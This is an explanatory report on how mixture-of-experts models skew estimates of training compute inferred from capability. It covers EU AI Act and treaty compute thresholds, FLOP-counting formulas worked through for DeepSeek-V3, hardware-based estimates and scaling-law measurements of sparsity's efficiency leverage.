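# Mixture-of-experts models and the inference of training compute from capability

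## Inferring training compute from what a model can do

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, and totals for large language models are written as powers of ten, such as 10^24, 10^25 or 10^26. The European Union ties legal duties to these totals, and several draft treaties would do the same. Usually only the developer knows a model's total, so researchers have suggested estimating it by testing how well the finished model performs and working out how much compute that performance normally takes. This method assumes that all models need about the same amount of compute to reach a given performance. Mixture-of-experts models, which run only part of their network on each piece of text, break that assumption because they need several times less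 compute than ordinary models to perform equally well.

### Why rules count operations

Regulators who want to examine risky models before release face a difficulty, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give several reasons for relying on training compute. More compute has generally produced stronger models. Developers can estimate a run's compute while planning it, and third parties such as cloud companies can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a rule based on it affects developers with large budgets and leaves small ones alone. Erben and colleagues see compute as a filter for picking out the ten or twenty most advanced models for closer scrutiny, and they don't think it can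 track a fixed level of capability for long.

Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose a systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP. The provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The provider may argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other grounds. The chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that since 2 August 2026 the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. A dispute over a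 model's training compute can therefore now lead to a fine.

Erben and colleagues advised raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26, because the lower figure catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. In April 2026, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would cross the 10^25 threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

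Most treaty proposals set a lower threshold and ban training above it. The figure of 10^24 FLOP goes back at least to October 2023, when *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed giving one international laboratory the sole right to train advanced models. A footnote suggests that cloud companies should block anyone else's training runs above 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper from the same month, recommends the same limit. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the limit into treaty language, with regulation starting at 10^21 FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes a proposal by Bilge with different thresholds, which would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint laboratory and ban it entirely above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

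The fullest draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that wants to halt work on AI far smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10^22, and prohibit more than 10^23 FLOP of further training on existing models. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps all three thresholds. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit capability itself, but they use compute as an "available proxy" because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

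### Running the relation backwards

A limit means little if the parties can't check each other. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split this checking into confirming that declared (self-reported) computing was what its owner says and confirming that there is no undeclared computing. Erben and colleagues find the same two problems in the EU, where a provider might understate a training run or never report it. Most of the remedies they discuss need somebody's cooperation. Inspectors can compare a provider's hardware records with its description of the model, ask cloud companies about their customers, or protect whistleblowers. About three quarters of the world's data centres are outside Europe, so many of the useful records are hard to obtain.

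One remedy needs little more than the model. It relies on scaling laws, the empirical relationships between the size of a training run and its result. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, and its pretraining loss is its average error in doing so. Loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute; Erben and colleagues reproduce a plot of 231 language models in which the larger runs clearly reach lower losses. Loss in turn predicts scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests with known answers. An outsider who has only the scores can therefore estimate the loss from them, and then estimate the compute from the loss.

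In its simplest form the first link is a power law,

L = (k / C)^α

where L is the loss, C the training compute, and k and α are constants fitted to models whose compute is public. Solving for C gives

C = k / L^(1/α)

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.05. Ten times the compute then lowers the loss by only about 11%. Because loss changes so slowly with compute, small differences in performance imply large differences in compute. An error of 1% in the loss shifts the compute estimate by about 22%.

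The fitted relation between compute and capability is the baseline. Suppose a provider declares 3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose scores match those of baseline models trained with 2 × 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommend treating models that do unusually well for their reported compute as a reason to investigate. They also suggest spot checks on models that providers have declared as clearly below the EU's threshold. If an undeclared model's scores suggest 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the regulator has grounds to suspect an unreported training run above that threshold. Erben and colleagues mention the method briefly in several parts of their study. Their fullest account is a single paragraph, which says the method could work "in theory" and gives no margin of error.

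Erben and colleagues report that compute correlates closely with pretraining loss, only weakly with average scores over many tasks, and not reliably with performance on any single task. An inspector should therefore use a broad set of benchmarks. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute, so a baseline fitted to old models will overstate how much compute a new one needed.

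Training after pretraining can also improve a model's capabilities with relatively little additional compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a model that probably builds on it and adds training in step-by-step reasoning and more computation when answering. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%, and the additional training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. Someone who estimated o1-high's training compute from its score, using models without such training as a baseline, would greatly overestimate it. Distillation, in which a small model is trained to imitate a larger one (its "teacher"), has a similar effect. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

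### Inside a mixture-of-experts layer

Reasoning training and distillation change what happens around the main training run. A mixture-of-experts model changes what each operation inside it buys.

Nearly all language models are transformers, stacks of layers with two main parts each. The first part, attention, lets every token draw information from other tokens in the text. The second, the feed-forward network, processes each token by itself. Both consist of parameters, or weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token. A mixture-of-experts model, or sparse model for short, has several feed-forward networks side by side where a dense model has one. These are the experts, and a small additional network, the router, chooses among them. (Engineers also use "sparse" for models in which they have set individual weights to zero, a different technique.)

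Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, describe what happens to a token on its way through. It arrives as a list of numbers, h. The router computes from h a score for each expert. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores and skips the others. A function known as softmax turns the scores of the chosen experts into positive weights, g. Each chosen expert then processes h, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to those weights:

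y = Σ gᵢ(h) · Eᵢ(h), summed over the k chosen experts

In a hypothetical layer with 16 experts, the router picks two for each token. For one token, it gives expert 5 a score of 2.0, expert 11 a score of 0.6, and the rest lower scores. Softmax over the top two scores gives weights of 0.80 and 0.20, so the layer's output is 0.80 times expert 5's output plus 0.20 times expert 11's. The other 14 experts do no arithmetic for this token, but the next token may go to any of them, and over a whole training run every expert processes a share of the text. The router learns its choices during training along with the rest of the model, without anyone assigning subjects to the experts.

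In this example, each token is a list of 1,000 numbers, and the layer's attention has 4 million parameters. An ordinary feed-forward network for this layer would be 4,000 units wide and have 8 million parameters. Each expert is half as wide, at 2,000 units, and has 4 million parameters.

| Part of the layer | Parameters it holds | Parameters one token uses |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4.00 million | 4.00 million |
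| Router | 0.02 million | 0.02 million |
| 16 experts, 2 chosen | 64.00 million | 8.00 million |
| Whole layer | 68.02 million | 12.02 million |

The layer has 68 million parameters in total. Its active parameters, those used to process a single token, are the shared parts and the two chosen experts, which together have 12 million. A dense layer with the ordinary feed-forward network would also have 12 million. The sparse layer therefore does about as much arithmetic per token as the dense one but has almost six times as many parameters to store what it learns.

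The activation ratio is the share of experts that a token uses, here 2 out of 16, or 12.5%. The lower it is, the sparser the model. It is easy to confuse with the share of parameters that a token uses, which in this layer is 12 out of 68, or 17.7%. The two differ because attention and the router work on every token no matter which experts the router picks. With S for the shared parameters, E for the parameters of all experts together and r for the activation ratio, the active share is

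(S + rE) / (S + E)

and that is always larger than r as long as some experts sit idle. With 64 experts instead of 16, still two chosen, the activation ratio drops to 3.1% and the active share only to 4.6%. Anyone who multiplies total parameters by the activation ratio to get the active ones will come out too low. In the layer with 16 experts the shortcut gives 8.5 million in place of 12 million, an error of nearly 30%.

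Granularity describes how finely a designer has divided the expert layer. It is the width of the ordinary feed-forward network divided by the width of one expert, so in the example it is 4,000 over 2,000, or 2. If the designer cuts every expert in half and lets the router choose four out of 32 instead of two out of 16, granularity rises to 4. Total parameters, active parameters and the activation ratio stay the same, apart from a slightly larger router. The router can now choose among 35,960 combinations of experts, up from 120. Jha and colleagues invert the ratio, so a granularity of 4 appears in their work as 1/4.

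Developers can train a sparse model from scratch or start from the weights of a dense model they have already trained. In the second method, called upcycling, part of the compute behind the finished model was used in an earlier run.

### Sparsity as a confounder

A confounder is a factor, often unseen, that is related to two quantities and distorts what one appears to reveal about the other. Sparsity confounds estimates of training compute based on performance. Sparse models need less training compute than dense models to reach the same performance, so estimates based on dense models will consistently be too high for them. Similarly, someone who estimates a hybrid car's petrol use from its mileage, assuming it is an ordinary petrol car, will overestimate how much it has burned.

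Suppose a dense and a sparse model get equal scores on every benchmark, but the dense one took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the sparse one took 5 × 10^24, a third as much. (The numbers are invented, but a gap of several-fold is realistic.) An inspector using a baseline fitted to dense models infers 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for both. For the sparse model, that figure is its dense-equivalent compute, the amount a dense model would have needed for the same performance. If the inspector mistakes it for the compute actually spent, an honest developer appears to have crossed the EU's threshold and hidden two thirds of the training compute. An inspector using a baseline fitted to sparse models infers 5 × 10^24 FLOP for both, so the dense model passes the check even though its training compute is above the threshold.

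The ratio between the two runs' training compute, 3 in this case, is the sparse model's efficiency leverage, provided that equal performance here also means equal loss. Erben and colleagues advise counting only the operations that involve active parameters, since idle experts do no work. By that rule, the sparse model's developer was right to declare the lower figure.

The same gap affects how capable a model can be under a given compute threshold. Scher and colleagues compare their limit of 10^24 FLOP with the training compute of three mixture-of-experts models: DeepSeek-V3 (about 3 × 10^24), DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). A dense model trained with as much compute as any of them would be weaker, so the limit is even tighter for developers of dense models than this comparison suggests.

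For a declared run, inspectors could learn from the training code or documentation whether the model is sparse. The draft by Scher and colleagues would give them the training code of every run above 10^22 FLOP, and the AI Act requires providers to document a model's design and hand over the documentation on request. An undeclared model comes with no such records. If its developer has not published the weights either, inspectors may have only the model's answers, and must guess from those whether it is dense or sparse before choosing a baseline.

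## Counting the training operations of a sparse model

Developers usually estimate the number of operations in a training run with a short formula based on the number of parameters and training tokens, rather than logging every operation. Unlike a dense model, a sparse model has two parameter counts, the total and the number used for each token, and the resulting estimates can differ by more than a factor of ten.

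### Six operations per active parameter

Almost all the arithmetic in a transformer is matrix multiplication. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each layer multiplies each of its weights by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight for every token. *Estimation*, the guide to Epoch AI's database of models, counts a multiply-and-add as two operations because chip makers quote speeds on that basis.

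The backward pass works out how each weight should change, and every layer now has two calculations to do. One finds how the prediction error depends on the layer's own weights. The other finds how the error depends on the numbers that came into the layer, which the layer before it needs for its own calculation. Each takes another multiplication and addition per weight, so the backward pass costs four operations and the whole cycle six:

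C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes, with repeated text counted each time. A frozen weight requires only four operations per token, as Erben and colleagues point out, because its gradient isn't needed.

In a sparse model, the experts that the router doesn't select have no effect on the prediction for that token, so the backward pass skips them, as the forward pass does.

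All the experts do work at some point in the run, though, so it may seem odd to leave most of them out of the total. The sum shows why this is right. Say each expert has e weights, and expert number i processes nᵢ tokens over the whole run, which takes 6 × e × nᵢ operations. The router sends each of the D tokens to k experts, so the experts' token counts add up to k × D and their operations to 6 × e × k × D. It makes no difference whether the router spreads the tokens evenly or sends most of them to a few favourites. With the shared parameters S, the total is

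C ≈ 6 × (S + k × e) × D

and the bracket is the active parameter count. For the 16-expert layer in the previous section, that comes to 72 million operations per token. Counting all 68 million parameters would give 408 million.

After each batch of text, a procedure called the optimiser adjusts every weight in the model, including those of every expert. But a batch holds millions of tokens. If the optimiser needs 20 operations per weight and the batch has 10 million tokens, it adds 0.000002 operations per weight per token, which is small enough to ignore.

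### DeepSeek-V3 counted both ways

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. It has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active on each token, and DeepSeek pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The two parameter counts give

active: 6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

total: 6 × (671 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP

The second figure is 18 times the first because 671 is 18 times 37. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP lies between them. V3's pretraining used a third of that threshold by the correct count and six times the threshold by the other. The mistake is easy to make because developers tend to advertise the total parameter count, which is the right number to use for a dense model.

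The previous section's shortcut of multiplying total parameters by the activation ratio errs in the other direction. V3's router selects 8 of 256 experts in a layer, or 3.1%, which would imply 21 billion active parameters and 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That estimate is more than 40% too low.

### What the short formula leaves out

The formula covers arithmetic that involves weights. Attention also compares tokens with one another, and that part involves no weights at all. For each attention head (one of several copies of the mechanism that run side by side), Epoch AI gives its forward cost per token as

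2 × L × (K + V)

where L is the length of the text in tokens, and K and V are the sizes of the two lists of numbers the head keeps for every token. In an ordinary transformer of width d, meaning that each token is a list of d numbers, the heads of one layer together need 4 × L × d operations. A language model looks only at earlier tokens, on average half the text, so the necessary work is 2 × L × d. The layer has about 12 × d² weights, which cost 24 × d² operations. Attention between tokens therefore adds a fraction of about

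L / (12 × d)

to the short formula's answer. This is small unless the texts are long. Erben and colleagues checked it on Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model from Meta. About 5% of its training used texts of 131,000 tokens and most of the rest used about 8,000. The short formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and their detailed count 4.06 × 10^25, which they put at a difference of about 6%.

The correction can be larger in a sparse model, because experts reduce the feed-forward arithmetic but not the comparisons between tokens. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and its heads are unusually large, with 192 dimensions for keys and 128 for values. At its pretraining length of about 4,000 tokens, the comparisons take about 10 billion operations per token in the forward pass, which adds 14% to the 74 billion for the active weights. At the same length, they would add only about 2% for Llama 3.1 405B.

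Embeddings have the opposite effect. The embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers by looking up a row, so Epoch AI assigns it zero operations, but its weights are usually included in the parameter count. In V3 the table has 0.9 billion weights, and including them overstates the total by about 2.5%. The error can be much larger in a small model. In Epoch AI's worked example, the original transformer of 2017, embeddings account for 62 million of about 210 million parameters, and the short formula overestimates the operations by more than a third. The output layer, which scores every word in the vocabulary, does require multiplication and belongs in the count.

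The router's parameters also count as active, although they rarely matter. In the 16-expert layer, they make up less than 0.2% of the active parameters. Shared experts matter more. They process every token regardless of which experts the router selects, so counting only the selected experts misses them. V3 has one shared expert in each sparse layer, and together they make up about 7% of its active parameters.

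DeepSeek also trained V3 with a module that predicts the token after next. Users can discard this module, and the figure of 37 billion active parameters doesn't include it. The module adds one layer and a second pass through the output layer, or about 1.5 billion active parameters, an increase of 4%. With all these corrections, V3's total rises from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

Some training software creates a further discrepancy by giving each expert a fixed number of places per batch. If the router sends an expert too many tokens, the surplus tokens skip it, and the run does less work than the formula predicts. If the router sends too few, the software fills the empty places with zeros (padding), and the chips multiply them anyway. Suppose the software in the 16-expert layer provides 25% more places than the tokens fill. The chips then do the work of 10 million expert parameters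 per token instead of 8 million, and the layer's total rises by 17%. Dropping one in twenty of the router's assignments would instead lower the total by about 3%. DeepSeek says it dropped no tokens in training V3.

In some models, the router chooses more experts for some tokens than for others. Since the operations rise in proportion to the number of experts, k should be the average number of experts per token over the whole training run. The average in the finished model may be different, because routing can change during training.

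### How the EU wants providers to count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out the EU's counting rules. The guidelines don't bind providers, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The annex on training compute lets providers choose any method, as long as the estimate is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30% and they document their assumptions. By comparison, Epoch AI, which usually works from outside the companies, allows a factor of three either way even for database entries it labels "confident".

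The annex gives the short formula, which uses the total number of parameters, only for "some dense" large language models. For other neural networks, providers multiply the number of passes by the operations in one full pass. For a sparse model, this counts only the operations that use active parameters, although the annex doesn't state this. Its eight worked examples are all small models, and none is described as sparse. A provider who copied the short formula without reading the condition could declare 6 × 10^25 operations for V3. The advice from Erben and colleagues to count only active parameters would prevent that mistake.

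According to a footnote, a dense model is large enough for the formula if it has far more parameters than one twelfth of the number of tokens in its context, the text it takes in at once. Practically every language model passes that test. One with a billion parameters and a context of a million tokens has 12,000 times that threshold. But if that model were 2,000 numbers wide and trained on texts of that length, comparing tokens would take about 40 times as much arithmetic as applying its weights. The ratio derived above compares one twelfth of the context with the model's width, so the footnote appears to use the parameter count where it should use the width.

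A 30% margin covers all the corrections to V3. If DeepSeek declared 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and the true figure was 3.8 × 10^24, the declaration would be within the margin. The margin matters more near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a provider that declares 7.7 × 10^24 may have reached it.

The Commission says that, as a general rule, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, whatever the numerical precision of the operations. If they train on private data that another model generated, they must also count the compute used to generate it, including any samples they discard. A provider that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count all 100. Generating text takes only forward passes, so a sparse generator uses about two operations per active parameter for each token. If a provider builds existing weights into the model, the compute used to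 train those weights counts too. Providers may leave out the compute used for publicly available synthetic data, safety tests, failed experiments and training a teacher model for distillation. They may also leave out recomputation, which means calculating intermediate results a second time because storing them would take too much memory, but the list of exclusions does not mention padding.

Erben and colleagues would set some of these boundaries differently. They would exclude synthetic data because other developers could reuse it, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act mentions it as something to count. They would also let providers skip detailed tracking of minor operations if these together made up less than 20% of the total.

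The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the Commission first published them. This could refer to a revised version, or it could be a mistake for 2025. According to the National Law Review, the July 2026 amendments to the AI Act did not change the timetable for the rules on general-purpose models.

### Counting from the chips

Providers can also ignore the model's design and start from the hardware:

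C = number of chips × running time × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the chip's maximum number of operations per second, according to its data sheet. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak that the run achieved. Epoch AI puts it at around 30–50% for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60% for language models. The method needs no parameter count. It also needs no correction for idle experts, because the chips spend no time on them.

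DeepSeek reports that V3's pretraining took 2.66 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. That is 54 days on the cluster of 2,048 chips that Erben and colleagues mention. The chips were NVIDIA H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, which NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. Each chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the usual 16-bit format. At that speed, the cluster would have performed 9.5 × 10^24 operations during pretraining, so a utilisation of 30–50% implies between 2.8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^24. Both the short formula's answer and the corrected one fall in that range. Using total parameters gives 6 × 10^25 operations, which would have required the chips to run at more than six times their peak speed.

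The estimate depends on which peak speed is used. DeepSeek did much of V3's arithmetic in an 8-bit format, in which the same chips have twice the peak speed. Using the 8-bit peak and assuming 50% utilisation gives 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just short of the EU threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using the smallest format when a chip handles several at once, and accept that the result may be too high. NVIDIA's data sheets also list a doubled peak "with sparsity". That figure applies when individual weights are set to zero, so using it for a mixture-of-experts model would wrongly double the estimate.

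Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 estimates from Epoch AI's data and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They suggest that providers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean (the square root of the product), which is within a factor of 1.18 of each estimate when the two are a factor of 1.4 apart. That works for ordinary disagreements. But if a provider had used total parameters for V3 and reported 6 × 10^25 alongside a hardware estimate of 3.8 × 10^24, the geometric mean would be 1.5 × 10^25, which would place a model well below the threshold above it. Erben and colleagues say that a large gap should prompt a closer look, and in this case the regulator should investigate the gap before averaging the estimates.

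The two methods can also agree for a bad reason. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, a study of sparse models by Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) at Amazon, defines utilisation in the usual way:

utilisation = (6 × active parameters × tokens) / (chips × time × peak speed)

When this utilisation figure is put into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the time and the peak speed cancel, leaving 6 × active parameters × tokens. A provider who understated its active parameters by half would therefore report half the true utilisation, and the two estimates would still match. For an independent check, an inspector needs a utilisation figure measured on the chips or taken from comparable runs. Measurements from the chips, however, include recomputation. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per active weight per token instead of six, a third more, which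 exceeds the Commission's margin.

### Why sparse models use chips less efficiently

Comparable runs are harder to find for sparse models, because their utilisation is often lower and varies more. A model like V3 is far too large for one chip's memory, so developers spread its experts over many chips. In every sparse layer, each chip must send the numbers representing its tokens to the chips that hold the chosen experts, and then collect the results. The backward pass repeats the exchange. The chips wait for the slowest connection unless the software is written to give them other work in the meantime. Sarkar and colleagues found that spreading experts over the chips within one server helped, but that spreading them across servers hurt.

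Small experts cause a second problem because chips are most efficient at large matrix multiplications. In one design that Sarkar and colleagues consider, a chip processes 8,192 tokens at a time and the router picks 2 of 96 experts for each token, so an average expert receives about 170 tokens. They warn that treating the experts' separate multiplications as one large one can overstate efficiency by up to a factor of ten.

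They built a model of these delays and used it to predict training time on 512 chips. Per useful operation, the sparsest design took up to 1.70 times as long as the least sparse one. Dividing the layer into finer experts made a bigger difference, up to 2.66 times. They then trained four of their designs for real:

| Total parameters | Active parameters | Granularity | Predicted utilisation | Measured utilisation (best run = 1) |
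|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65.8 billion | 7.3 billion | 2 | 23.3% | 1.00 |
| 66.0 billion | 8.5 billion | 4 | 21.8% | 0.91 |
| 250.0 billion | 8.5 billion | 4 | 14.0% | 0.84 |
| 126.4 billion | 5.6 billion | 8 | 11.6% | 0.69 |

The runs came out in the predicted order, but the differences between them were smaller than predicted. The run with the finest experts was predicted to need twice as much chip time per operation as the fastest run, but needed only about 1.45 times as much. The second and third runs have the same number of active parameters, so the short formula gives them the same compute per token. The third has almost four times as many total parameters as the second and took about 8% more chip time per operation.

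The low absolute utilisation figures matter most to an inspector. Sarkar and colleagues searched for the best design to train on 256 of NVIDIA's newer B200 chips in 20 days. The best design had a predicted utilisation of only 12.4%, so its training run would perform 1.2 × 10^23 useful operations. An inspector who knew the chips and the dates and assumed a normal 40% would estimate 4 × 10^23, more than three times too many. Sarkar and colleagues attribute the penalty for fine experts partly to the software they used. Sparse models can do far better, since V3's GPU-hours imply a utilisation of 35–40% of the 16-bit peak.

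Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method to regulators, because it is simple, works for any training technique and lets developers keep their designs secret. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has the details, since the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation. Epoch AI's reason seems stronger for sparse models. The developer's figures for active parameters and tokens give V3's compute to within about 15%, while a guess at utilisation can be wrong by a factor of three. The GPU-hours are still worth asking for, because they set an upper limit on compute that doesn't depend on which parameter count is used.

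## How much training compute sparsity saves at equal loss

Efficiency leverage is the training compute of a dense model divided by that of a sparse model with the same pretraining loss, with both counted by the same rule. Researchers have measured it by training hundreds of small models of both kinds. Their fitted formulas put it between about 3 and 7 for designs that use one expert in 32. It is much less certain whether those values hold for models trained with thousands of times more compute.

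### Comparing designs fairly

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Chinese company Ant Group, introduced the term "leverage". It compares a dense design with a sparse one, rather than two individual models. Leverage is the compute the dense design needs to reach a given loss, divided by the compute the sparse design needs to reach the same loss, when each uses the best model size, number of tokens and training settings for its compute. Some papers give the saving as a percentage instead. A saving of 40% is a leverage of 1 / (1 − 0.4), or about 1.7.

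The training settings matter because poor settings can make either design look worse than it is. An expert learns only from the tokens that the router sends it, which are a small part of each batch. Tian and colleagues found that at larger budgets sparse models therefore do best with bigger batches and a slightly lower learning rate (smaller weight adjustments). In *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) derived a rule that cuts the learning rate by 58% for a model with 32 experts. When they left the number of experts out of the rule, it picked clearly worse settings for that model. Reusing settings tuned on dense models for sparse ones will therefore understate the leverage.

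### Loss at a fixed budget

In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained models at Apple with five compute budgets from 3 × 10^19 to 10^21 FLOP. They varied the share of idle experts from zero (a dense model) to 98%. They also varied the model's size within each budget. Because the budget was fixed, models with more active parameters trained on fewer tokens.

They then fitted a smooth surface to the losses at each budget, as a function of total parameters and the share of idle experts. As total parameters increase, loss falls and then rises, because a small model lacks capacity and a large one is trained on too little text. Loss fell steadily as the share of idle experts increased at every budget, and the slope looked much the same at the largest budget as at the smallest. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones, but fewer active parameters.

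Abnar and colleagues summarised the results in a single formula:

L(N, D, S) = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ · N^γ) + e

N is the total number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and S the share of idle experts, so 1 − S is the activation ratio. The first two terms also appear in scaling laws for dense models, and they shrink as the model and its training text grow. The third depends only on sparsity. Its fitted exponent λ is negative (−0.17), so the term falls as more experts are idle, from 0.46 in a dense model to 0.26 with one expert in 32 active. For a fixed N, the fourth term rises as more experts are idle. Its two exponents are almost equal, at 0.16, so it depends on the product of N and 1 − S, which is roughly the number of active parameters. The last term, e, is a constant 0.94.

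The paper doesn't list values for leverage in its text, but they can be calculated from the fitted coefficients. The table compares the best dense model that can be trained with 10^21 FLOP (predicted loss 2.27 under the formula) with the sparse models that reach the same loss using the least compute. The values are for experts as large as an ordinary feed-forward network.

| Experts active | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Leverage |
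|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (dense) | 2.5 billion | 2.5 billion | 67 billion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.9 billion | 5.6 billion | 53 billion | 2.9 × 10^20 | 3.5 |
| 1 in 32 | 0.5 billion | 13 billion | 48 billion | 1.5 × 10^20 | 6.6 |

The last row is less certain than the one above it. With one expert in 32 active, 97% are idle. The sparsest models that Abnar and colleagues used to fit the formula had 95% idle, and a group they held back to test it had 98%. The formula explained 99% of the variation in loss among the models used for the fit and 68% among those held back.

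### One formula for dense and sparse models

Ludziejewski and colleagues trained over 280 models with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. Their sparse models had between 2 and 32 experts, each as large as an ordinary feed-forward network, and sent each token to just one of them. The joint law they fitted is

L = a · Ê^δ · N^(α + γ ln Ê) + b · Ê^ω · D^(β + ζ ln Ê) + c

where N now means active parameters and Ê is an adjusted count of the experts, which allows for small benefits when there are very few experts or very many. The formula looks complicated, but for any fixed number of experts it reduces to the usual three terms. A dense model and a model with 32 experts have these losses:

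dense: L = 30.4 / N^0.182 + 54.0 / D^0.197 + 1.36

32 experts: L = 16.5 / N^0.156 + 235 / D^0.265 + 1.36

The formulas give the least compute that a dense model and a mixture-of-experts model each need to reach a given loss, and the leverage is the ratio of the first to the second. Compared with a dense run of 10^20 FLOP, the leverage is 1.7 with 8 experts and 2.8 with 32. Compared with a dense run of 10^22 FLOP, it rises to 1.9 and 3.3, but these two figures are extrapolations, because the largest run in the study used only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP.

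These values are around half of those from Abnar and colleagues at the same activation ratio, perhaps partly because Ludziejewski and colleagues dropped surplus tokens during training, while Abnar and colleagues dropped none. Ludziejewski and colleagues expect that keeping every token and using smaller experts would increase the benefit. The two groups also used different text and training settings. Neither group tested the other's recipe, so it is hard to say how much each difference contributes.

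### Predicting leverage and testing the prediction

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models with up to 28 billion parameters. They first found good training settings for each compute budget, then changed one design feature at a time, mostly with budgets between 3 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^20 FLOP. They trained each model on more than three times the compute-optimal number of tokens because developers usually train that way. To vary the activation ratio, they kept the work per token constant and increased the number of experts from 2 to 256. The lowest ratio they tried, 0.8%, gave the lowest loss at every budget.

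Their formula predicts leverage directly, without first predicting loss:

leverage = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C

Â is the activation ratio plus a constant, 0.016. G is the granularity, which has a moderate effect on the result, and C is the compute budget. Leverage is above 1 because Â is below 1 and the whole exponent is negative. The added constant makes the benefit level off at very low activation ratios. At 10^22 FLOP and the best granularity, an activation ratio of 3.1% gives a leverage of about 7, and a quarter of that ratio gives only about 11.

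The coefficient d, which is −0.076, determines how leverage changes with compute. At a ratio of 3.1%, each tenfold increase in the compute budget multiplies leverage by about 1.26. Tian and colleagues fitted the formula only to cases with leverage below 6, and it predicted the higher-leverage cases well.

Tian and colleagues also ran a much larger test. They trained Ling-mini-beta, which has 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active, and uses 13 of 385 experts per layer on each token. They trained it and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens, so the ratio of compute is the ratio of active parameters, a little over 7. By the short formula, the sparse run took about 5 × 10^21 FLOP and the dense one 3.7 × 10^22.

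The two models performed almost equally well, with the sparse one averaging 45.5 over a large set of benchmarks and the dense one 44.0. The paper is inconsistent about the loss, however. In the introduction, Ling-mini-beta has the lower final loss, but in the detailed results its loss is about 0.01 higher than the dense model's. Going by the slope of the dense curve from Ludziejewski and colleagues, a gap of 0.01 corresponds to roughly 15% of the compute at this scale, which would bring the leverage down to a little over 6. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, but it is the most direct check of leverage in these studies, and the result was close to the prediction.

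### Whether the saving grows with scale

In an older paper, *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark and colleagues (2022) varied model size and the number of experts, and concluded instead that sparse models were more efficient only up to a certain size. If that were true of today's largest models, inspectors could ignore sparsity when estimating their compute.

Clark and colleagues trained all their models on the same amount of text. Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024) attributed the shrinking gains to this and to the fixed size of the experts. According to Abnar and colleagues, sparse models beat dense ones at any compute budget once both were adjusted. Tian and colleagues agree that the fixed amount of text contributed. Sparse models do best with more tokens than dense ones, so training both on the same amount leaves the sparse models undertrained. Sparse models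 also improve more slowly at first, and the dense model was ahead of Ling-mini-beta early in training.

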